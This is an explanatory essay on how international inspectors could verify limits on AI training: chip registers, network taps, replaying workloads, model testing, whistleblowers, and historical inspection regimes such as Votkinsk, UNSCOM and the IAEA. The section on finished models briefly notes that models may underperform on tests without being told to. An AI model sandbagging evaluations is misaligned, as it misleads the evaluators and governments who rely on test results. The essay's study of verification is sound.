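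Network taps would copy a random sample of the chips' traffic, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared work should produce. The best versions need redesigned networking hardware. A related proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, but it does not cover undeclared compute.

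Inspectors would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total computing work done. A trusted computer would repeat random segments of the declared training to check whether they gave the declared results. Inspectors could then subtract the confirmed work from the estimated total to see whether enough was left over for a secret run.

This subtraction is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run honestly declared as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim the same overhead and use the difference for something else. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hide five runs at that limit in the difference.

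Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer users' questions on their own. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras behind. The slow connections might block some permitted uses, such as video, and progress in distributed training could make the restriction ineffective.

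All these methods need the host's consent. The technical ones that examine code or data also need equipment that both sides trust, and they observe more people than a chip count does. Repeating part of a workload requires the developer to keep the original data, which includes users' requests if the rules cover deployment as well as training. Some of those requests may contain medical information.

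### Finished models

Inspectors can also test the finished model, which is closer to what most people worry about. To confirm that the tested model is the one in use, a computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights and code during the test and again in deployment. Any change to the model would change the fingerprint, but a match doesn't rule out a stronger model elsewhere.

The tests may also be misleading. A developer can make a model underperform, and a model may do so without being told to. According to MIRI, AI capabilities in 2026 are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a chip count is of the number of chips. Testing mainly observes the developer, whose most valuable secrets are in the weights, and testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation.

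Scher and Thiergart's time estimates generally get longer as inspectors move from counting hardware to examining what it does. The estimates include the time needed to put each method into practice. In the table, "high" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is still necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
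|---|---|---|
| Chip register and on-site counts | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside the chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

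The estimates, which date from November 2024, assume a large, committed government effort. That effort has not begun, so the two years since then do not count toward the estimated time.

### People

Baker and colleagues' remaining three approaches are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Interviews work mainly by exposing inconsistencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists researchers, data centre operators, hardware vendors and heating and ventilation technicians among the people who might know about a site. Under its proposal, each country would do most of the interviewing at home, and international inspectors would make spot checks.

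Whistleblowers come forward deliberately, and the same draft describes them as especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways of learning what insiders know. But a state could watch its engineers' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of theirs. Employees could also read the official declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret project might still remember that a supposedly idle cluster was busy all spring.

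The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. Both figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because colleagues' decisions are not independent and a government would choose the most loyal people. Teams could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

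Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The American securities regulator's programme gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three people received $83 million. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie-detection technology because governments could easily abuse it.

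Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without the other side's consent, but third parties have more trouble checking their evidence, and states with weak agencies would have to depend on states with stronger ones. All three approaches involve observing individuals. An employee suspected of talking to inspectors could lose a job or, in some countries, suffer much worse, while an operator whose chip count is wrong may just have to answer questions.

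### False alarms

Every method also produces some false alarms, which can outnumber the true ones when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 sites, of which two are breaking the rules. The screening flags 95% of violators and 5% of compliant sites. On average, it flags 1.9 violators and 49.9 of the 998 compliant sites, so only about 4% of the roughly 52 flags are correct.

A flag raises the probability that a site is in violation from 0.2% to 4%, which justifies a closer look but is far from proof. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous evidence: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive access, pause its computers, and impose a partial penalty. If inspectors went straight to a pause, they would shut down about 50 innocent operators to stop two violators. Operators with unusual work, such as a university running scientific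 simulations, would probably be flagged more often than a company running a standard chatbot. Even with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, an honest site would have a 40% chance of at least one in a decade, if the years were independent.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 1.8 violators and 2.5 innocent sites under suspicion, raising the share of true flags to 42%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. An unusual workload that produces a misleading power reading might well produce a misleading temperature reading too, but it would not affect an interview.

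Chip counts have the same problem. If one chip in 1,000 is away for repair or wrongly recorded, inspectors who pick 300 will find at least one missing at 26% of large, honest sites. Raising an alarm only when three or more are missing would reduce false alarms to about 0.4%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a site with 1% of its chips missing from 95% to 58%. If inspectors picked 1,000 chips and raised an alarm at five or more missing, they could keep false alarms at about 0.4% and catch 97% of those sites. However, they would have to examine more than three times as many chips at every honest site.

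## Choosing who inspects

Examining three times as many chips means sending more people into more data centres, and a host may care more about who sent them than how many come. The operator of a Chinese data centre would probably respond quite differently to an American official, an international civil servant and an inspector on loan from an existing agency. Other governments would also disagree about whose findings to believe.

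### Three kinds of inspector

The states in an agreement can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They can create a treaty body with its own inspectors, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100. Or they can use an existing agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 assigned its inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was then eleven years old.

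| Inspector | What it usually sees | Who tends to believe it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party | Particular items, in detail | Its own government and allies | Each state pays for its own teams and for escorting the other's |
| A treaty body | Whole sites and areas, often through permanent cameras and seals | States with no stake in the dispute | Years of setting up, then a shared budget |
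| A borrowed agency | Whatever its existing methods suit | Those who already trusted it | Less to set up, but the new work competes with the old |

Having states inspect each other is simplest when there are only two. Ten states form 45 pairs, and the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024 form 17,955. Few states would want to inspect all the others, but those that could not afford inspection teams could not check anything themselves. A treaty body can inspect a site once for all members and, at least in principle, give small members the same findings as large ones.

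Using an existing agency would save years of negotiation over offices, hiring and legal privileges, but none is an obvious fit for AI. The IAEA knows how to run inspections but has little reason to employ people who understand AI training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the network of government AI safety institutes, together with the international AI summits, could eventually lead to an agency that carries out inspections. The institutes have technical staff, but each belongs to a government, so a country inspected by a foreign institute would see little difference from being inspected by that institute's government.

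### What past agreements chose

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University invited about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to spend two days working with its database of arms control agreements. Two of the resulting articles analyse the same 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. One of them, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%) were party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 20 (53%) were party-on-party, 10 (26%) used a body that the treaty had created and 8 (21%) used an outside body.

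Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, where one party has accused another, although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. If each of the 13 belongs to a separate mechanism, about 43% of institutional mechanisms include a challenge, compared with 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most in hostile situations. This is plausible, since a state that investigates its own accusation has an interest in the result.

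*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. States in bilateral treaties depend more on their own satellites and sensors. Bilateral treaties contain all ten clauses that forbid interference with these systems and all seven that forbid concealment from them.

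Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements in their article and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 in theirs, perhaps because one team treated a protocol as a separate agreement. The difference does not affect the percentages, which refer to mechanisms, but it suggests treating work done in two days with some caution.

Even a more accurate count of mechanisms would also not show how often they were used. Each mechanism is a provision in an agreement, and the database gives a clause that nobody ever used the same weight as one that led to thousands of visits. The nine institutional challenge provisions are therefore not a count of challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have tended not to invoke their right to a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

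The 99 mechanisms are also not independent of each other. According to NTI, an American research group on nuclear threats, the INF Treaty served as an example for later agreements, including the START I treaty on long-range weapons. In some of the 58 bilateral cases, the two governments may therefore have been repeating an earlier choice. The data leave out agreements that failed because the parties could not agree on an inspector, and they show how common each model was but not how well it worked.

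In just over half of the multilateral mechanisms, the parties still monitor each other, so the number of members clearly isn't the only thing that affects who inspects. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, the main parties may each send observers to any other party's stations. A group of states with AI industries could copy this without creating an organisation, though members without experts would gain little from the right to visit.

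### Living beside a missile factory

From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living next to one of the other's missile plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the American inspection agency's official history, explains why. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, still assembled the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The second stages were easier to tell apart, because the SS-20's was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

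Up to 30 Americans could watch the plant's gates day and night for up to 13 years. They could walk the perimeter, and measure and X-ray any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened and look inside. They had no right to enter the plant. They could therefore learn very precisely whether SS-20s were leaving, but almost nothing about how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

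The United States had no similar missile in production, so for reciprocity it offered a privately owned rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Soviet inspectors there used a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether any cargo was as large as the first stage of the banned Pershing II missile. The plant had stopped making Pershing motors in 1987, so the Soviet inspectors probably learned less than the Americans at Votkinsk. Equal inspection rights also led to unequal numbers of visits elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that American teams carried out 245 inspection missions in the first year and Soviet teams carried out 97. The Soviet Union had 1,846 missiles to destroy, more than the United States.

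Inspection put a considerable burden on the Utah plant, which needed a nine-foot fence two miles long around 185 acres and had 400 to 500 vehicles going in and out every week. On the American side, a contractor supplied up to 23 of the 30 residents at Votkinsk, including technicians, linguists and cooks, under a $1.8 million contract. Military officers supervised the contractor's staff.

Keeping 30 people at one plant all year takes 10,950 person-days. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,300 sites around the world, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Keeping teams of 30 at a dozen AI data centres all year would take about nine times as many days as the IAEA's inspectors spent. Cameras could replace many of these people, and most data centres would not need their own cooks. Even so, the comparison explains why treaty bodies have invested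 so much in remote monitoring.

The Soviet Union also watched the inspectors at Votkinsk. A nurse who worked there recalled that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day in advance for permission to leave, often didn't get it, and always had an escort outside. The Soviet Union could therefore limit what the Americans learned about a secret city without hindering their monitoring of its railcars.

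The worst dispute, in March 1990, was over the X-ray machine. Soviet officials had not agreed that it was ready for use, and had raised concerns about radiation safety and the storage of its magnetic tapes. When a railcar with a missile came out on 1 March, the two sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do. On 9 March the Soviet side announced it was taking the railcar away. The American commander had the canister opened and looked inside, but two more missiles left that day without an X-ray.

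The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments then sent experts, who spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and the machine was working by the end of the month. No neutral body ruled on who was right. Both sides had reasons to settle, since each had inspectors at the other's plant and the diplomats negotiating the START treaty were watching closely. A dispute between a powerful state and a weak one might not end as well, because the weak state would have less to withhold in return.

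### American eavesdropping in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes, and gave the nuclear work to an existing agency, the IAEA. UNSCOM relied mainly on experts whom governments lent and paid. Any new treaty body could face the same staffing problem, although UNSCOM was formally an arm of the Security Council and was not created by a treaty.

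According to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), UNSCOM accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported missiles of banned range and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995. Fourteen of the 20 members of the panel that made this assessment came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work.

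UNSCOM also ran cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Most of these messages concerned ordinary military matters that were of no use to UNSCOM.

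American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and thought it worth taking, because the information was so valuable and discovery so unlikely. They kept the operation secret from UNSCOM's chairmen, the Swede Rolf Ekeus and the Australian Richard Butler. Ekeus doubted the story, saying that the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians, who regularly took them apart, should have found anything that did not belong. Gellman's account rests on documents and unnamed officials. The US government had denied placing agents on UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge, but it declined to repeat the denial.

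In a separate, undisputed operation, the United States intercepted the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services that were hiding the weapons, at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how Washington passed on the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. The rest was valuable because the same services also protected Saddam Hussein, and press reports at the time said it had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The cooperation was authorised, but it gave one member state more intelligence than the inspectors received.

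These disclosures alone did not end the inspections. Iraq had obstructed them for years and had banned them in August 1998, five months before the first reports appeared. But Iraq had also long accused UNSCOM of spying, and the accusation now looked largely correct. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General all worried about the effect on future arms control agreements.

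In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by eleven votes to none with four abstentions. UNMOVIC's organisational plan, published the following April (United Nations, 2000), made most of its staff UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. The panel had also recommended that intelligence flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. By late 2000 UNMOVIC had 43 core staff from 20 countries.

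The change came with a loss of expertise, because about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by the time of the plan and taken most of their experience with them. The new staffing didn't quickly restore access either. Iraq let no inspectors back until November 2002, under the threat of war. Independent staffing removes one reason to refuse inspections, but a government may have others.

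### Whose findings other states believe

When two states inspect each other, a third has to decide which of them to trust. The INF Treaty's inspection rights lasted only 13 years and had lapsed long before the 2010s, when the United States began accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reported that Russia denied the missile had the range the United States alleged and refused to let Americans examine it. The United States withdrew from the treaty the next year. Other governments without their own satellites or spies had no independent finding to rely on.

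A treaty body or agency can provide an inspector, but the accused may reject it. In June 2024, Iran had still not reversed its decision to bar several IAEA inspectors, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, Iran accused the agency of giving Israel information for the attacks. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called this a lie. By September 2026 Iran had cut off nearly all access, and at the end of November it was still refusing access, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

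The European Union, meanwhile, supports the agency's work as "professional, independent and impartial" (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*, 2026). An institution's findings may therefore be more persuasive to governments outside a dispute than to the government under suspicion. That is still useful, since those outside governments decide whether to join sanctions. Iran's charge is also very easy to make, and after Iraq outsiders cannot dismiss it simply because an international agency denies it.

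Cutting inspectors off from intelligence agencies altogether would protect the inspectors' reputation but deprive them of important help in finding secret sites. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that the two need each other. Hosts are more willing to admit international inspectors because other states see them as legitimate, while intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accordingly proposes a draft agreement in which American and Chinese intelligence supplement the treaty body's work.

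Governments often hesitate to pass on such tips because a published accusation could reveal their sources. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an organisation can solve this problem if it is able to keep intelligence secret. They find that governments shared more once the IAEA had become better at protecting what they gave it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But even if intelligence flows only to the agency, which stops inspectors from spying for a government, well-informed states gain some quiet influence over what it investigates and can steer inspectors toward their rivals. An AI treaty body could reduce this influence by accepting tips from many countries and publishing how often each country's tips led to an inspection, without revealing what the tips contained.

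### Hiring inspectors who understand AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. The lowest industry figure is almost four times the highest figure for inspectors. Arms control agencies have mostly recruited from fields with few well-paid private jobs, so they have little experience competing with salaries this high.

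Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a modest sum for governments that regard AI as a serious danger. It is roughly the price of 3,300 H100 chips at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume. The pay scale is probably a harder problem, since member states may not accept an organisation whose inspectors earn several times as much as its director.

Not every inspector needs to be able to build a frontier model. Technicians can count chips, check cables and maintain cameras, much as contractors at Votkinsk maintained the gates and scanners. Scher and Thiergart stress that more physical access can often make up for technical methods that don't yet exist, which would also reduce the need for scarce experts. But physical inspection takes many hours of work, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, and this offsets part of the benefit. A treaty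 body would still need some people who can tell whether a developer's account of a training run makes sense, and these are the people companies most want to hire.

National governments have the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most of them struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and therefore prefers private auditors under public supervision. It also warns about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients, as happened before the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Inspectors on a public salary would not depend on the companies for income, but they might depend on them for their next job. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an inspector who wanted to return to industry would probably apply to one they had inspected.

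A limit on how long inspectors can serve makes this more likely. The OPCW caps employment at seven years, which keeps staff from becoming too comfortable but, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, also drives experienced people away. Under such a cap, an average of at least one inspector in seven has to leave each year. Longer careers would preserve more knowledge and make an inspector's next employer less important, though an inspector who stayed for twenty years might know little about current models.

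A treaty body could bar former inspectors from working for a developer for two years after they leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so a former inspector could miss one to four rounds of progress while waiting. Few good engineers would accept that without compensation. Paying their salaries for those two years would add about 29% to the salary cost of a seven-year appointment, and they would still earn far less than in industry. New recruits would also need to sell any shares in companies they might inspect, which could be expensive for someone leaving a fast-growing developer.

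### Keeping inspectors honest

A mixed team makes it harder for one government to misuse an inspection, because a colleague from another country might notice. A team inspecting a Chinese data centre might consist of an American, a Chinese national and someone from a third country, all of whom would sign the record. However, UNSCOM had Swedish and Australian chairmen and a multinational staff, and by Gellman's account this didn't prevent the eavesdropping, because one government supplied the specialists who maintained the relays. Mixing nationalities therefore matters most in small technical groups whose work nobody else understands. It is also difficult there, because a large share of the people who could do such work for AI are American or Chinese, or have worked for companies in those countries.

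All the inspectors at Votkinsk came from one side, and the safeguards were procedural. Inspectors worked in pairs and recorded measurements on forms both governments had agreed on. Soviet escorts were present for every measurement, and each side kept an original of the monthly report, so neither could change it later without the other knowing. A treaty body could do much the same with digital records by giving the host a signed copy of each reading when inspectors take it.

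Rotation limits how friendly inspectors become with their hosts. After the first 16 months, the American team leaders at Votkinsk usually changed every month or two, but several of the same officers returned repeatedly, so the team kept some of its experience. In AI verification, rotation also increases the number of people who have seen inside a data centre and could later sell or repeat what they learned. A host worried about theft might reasonably prefer a few familiar inspectors to many new ones.

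An AI inspectorate could publish how it draws samples and how many missing chips raise an alarm, but not the dates and places of its visits. UNMOVIC planned to restrict information about forthcoming inspections to staff who needed it. The Security Council's panel also wanted inspectors to see the final reports of missions they had worked on, which would let them object if headquarters had changed their conclusions.

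These rules apply to people, but the hidden antennas in Iraq were in equipment. At Votkinsk, the Americans had to list every item they brought, and Soviet officials checked the shipments in Moscow before they went on to the plant. For Iraq, the panel recommended that the inspectors buy their monitoring technology independently. An AI treaty body could follow both examples by buying from several countries and letting the host examine a random share of the devices before installation. But if Gellman is right, Iraqi technicians took the camera relays apart and still missed the antennas. A network tap would be harder to clear of suspicion, because it normally copies the data a spy would want.

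## Deciding how much the inspector may see

In most inspections, including those that use a network tap, the access that lets an inspector confirm compliance can also expose things the host has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

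### Too little access, or too much

Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for the lack of arms control, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, to be incomplete. A state that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side look. With enough access, inspectors would discover cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. Something must therefore make states refuse that much access.

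Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. A deal between them needs a minimum level of transparency. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future gains, the first state complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the value the deal creates, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward and later take away. Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and λ is 10%. The rival then needs at least a 44% chance of detecting the effort if *G* is 60, and at least 89% if *G* is 100.

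The deal also needs a limit on transparency. Monitoring gives the rival information that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the rival would gain more from using that information than from keeping the deal. If the host can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance of detection, the first deal in the example is possible and the second is not. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some deal would always be possible, because the host could keep allowing more access until the rival was satisfied.

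States don't need to admit inspectors when satellites and spies provide enough transparency. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide in a dockyard. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might show how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a weakness it could accept only while other countries didn't know about it.

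Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of his security service. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of weapons. But a refusal is fairly weak evidence of a violation when the host keeps another secret in the same building.

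According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused all the spending. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always claim that it needs to protect its secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement, sometimes with intensive verification.

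The trade-off is worst when the restricted activity looks like a permitted one and takes place at a site that holds other secrets. AI has both problems, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or plan military operations, and a data centre also holds model weights and customers' data. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state that mixed military and commercial work in one data centre would have a stronger case for refusing inspectors, and might mix them for that reason.

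### From twenty inspections to none

In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union had to express access as a number of inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismometer, so the United States and Britain wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union countered in August 1960 with three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew that offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three.

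An American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, rejected any quota that rested on "a purely political decision". But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Kennedy administration was divided over how many inspections it needed.

The number of visits did matter. Suppose 100 tremors a year remain unexplained, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors visit a random selection and recognise any test they visit. Three visits would give them a 27% chance of finding at least one test, seven a 53% chance, and twenty a 90% chance. But nobody could calculate the right number, because it depended on how many tests a cheat would need and how much risk it would accept.

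In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about a deadlock over what to settle first. The letter is reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to start by fixing the number of inspections, while they wanted to agree first on how inspections would work. Their reluctance is understandable, since twenty visits to sites chosen by the host could be worth less than three to sites chosen by the inspectors. They also noted that each side hesitated to change its position on the number because it would be conceding something without getting a treaty in return.

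The letter suggested a quota covering several years. The newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said the offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years. A multi-year quota would let inspectors save visits for a suspicious year. Under an annual quota, the host knows it is safe for the rest of the year once inspectors have made their last visit. A multi-year quota would reduce this problem, though it would return near the end of the seven years.

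None of this worked. On 15 July Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They replied that they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections. The three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Underground testing remained legal. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this outcome, since the parties banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those they needed access to detect.

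Negotiators on AI could easily haggle in the same way over how many data centres inspectors may visit each year, or how many computations they may check. Agreeing first on who chooses the centres and computations would make the number meaningful.

### Managed access

Managed access eases the trade-off by letting the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers or ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that nothing it has closed off is being used for banned purposes.

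The INF Treaty became possible partly through a similar compromise. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. The two sides later settled on narrower access, including the scanner at Votkinsk's gates, which could identify banned missiles and reveal little else. American negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that they would see enough.

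Nuclear researchers have developed this kind of sensor further. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites CIVET and TRIS, two systems that analyse radiation measurements from nuclear weapons inside an isolated device. With CIVET, inspectors see only a yes-or-no conclusion, because the measurements could reveal the weapon's design. But the host may fear that the device secretly records the measurements, and the inspector may fear that it always gives the answer the host wants. Cankaya reports that after three decades of trying to build electronics both sides could trust, researchers had succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

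Physical covers would protect some secrets in an AI data centre, such as the layout of the cooling system. They help less when an inspector has to check computations, because the evidence and the secret are often the same data. To confirm which model answered a question, a person or machine has to process the model's weights, the data a spy would most like to steal.

### A low-trust system, step by step

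Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes a way to process this data without showing it to the inspectors. The design assumes two hostile states, each working with all its own companies. The prover would cheat, and the verifier would steal secrets, if they could do so unnoticed. A prover that cheats secretly has to avoid detection every time, so the verifier can rely on random checks.

The prover first groups its servers into enclosures that each hold perhaps a few hundred AI chips and connect to the outside only through monitored fibre-optic cables. Where a cable leaves an enclosure, a splitter copies the light to a network tap. The splitter is just fused glass, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

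The tap converts all the traffic, whether part of a chatbot's answer or a file transfer, into hashes. These are digital fingerprints like the one that can identify a tested model, and nobody can feasibly work back from them to the data. The tap signs the hashes so the verifier can confirm where they came from. The hashes go to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original traffic and a log of what it claims each part was.

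The prover needs to know that the tap is sending only hashes. It receives a copy of the tap's output and compares it with hashes it calculates from its own records. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so the prover passes the signal through a gateway that converts it to electricity and back, which removes such messages. The verifier has no reason to trust this gateway, so the verifier gets a copy of the gateway's output and compares it with the input.

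Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the prover fails the challenge. The prover cannot make up an innocent version afterwards, because the verifier already has the hashes.

The prover enters the data into a secure auditing environment in its own data centre. This environment is cut off from other networks and might be as small as three server racks. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set repeats the original computation, which takes powerful AI chips that nobody can fully trust. A simpler trusted device therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output the prover claimed, so that a compromised chip can't copy it.

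The computers also check whether the computation broke a rule, for example by running an unapproved model. They release a result only if they all agree, and both sides receive it in a format the sides have settled in advance. The result might be just a list of the hashes checked or, if there is a problem, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

| Step | Who builds the device? | Who can inspect it? | Who chooses the question? | Who reads the answer? |
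|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | The verifier supplies the taps | Both can inspect the splitters and cables; the prover checks the tap's output | Nobody, because the tap hashes everything | Both get the hashes; only the prover keeps the traffic |
| Sending the hashes | The prover supplies the gateway | The verifier compares its input and output | Nobody | Both |
| Issuing a challenge | The verifier supplies the sender | Both can inspect the one-way link | The verifier, at random | The prover sees which hashes the verifier chose |
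| Repeating the computation | Prover, verifier and third party each supply computers | Each relies on its own and compares the results | Whoever writes and approves the checking software | Only the computers |
| Releasing the result | The prover supplies the gateway | The verifier compares its input and output | The parties, when they agree on the format | Both |

Choosing hashes at random gives the verifier little chance to pry. Most of the political power lies in the checking software, which determines what counts as a violation and which the parties can replace later. Cankaya considers this an advantage, because a cheat would have to anticipate software that nobody has written yet. But an honest host would also have to agree to that software before it exists. Requiring both sides to approve every program would protect the host, but it would also let the host block checks it wanted to avoid.

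Other states would have to take the result on trust unless they had helped to choose the third party. Even the two main parties could have trouble interpreting a mismatch, which might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to future work.

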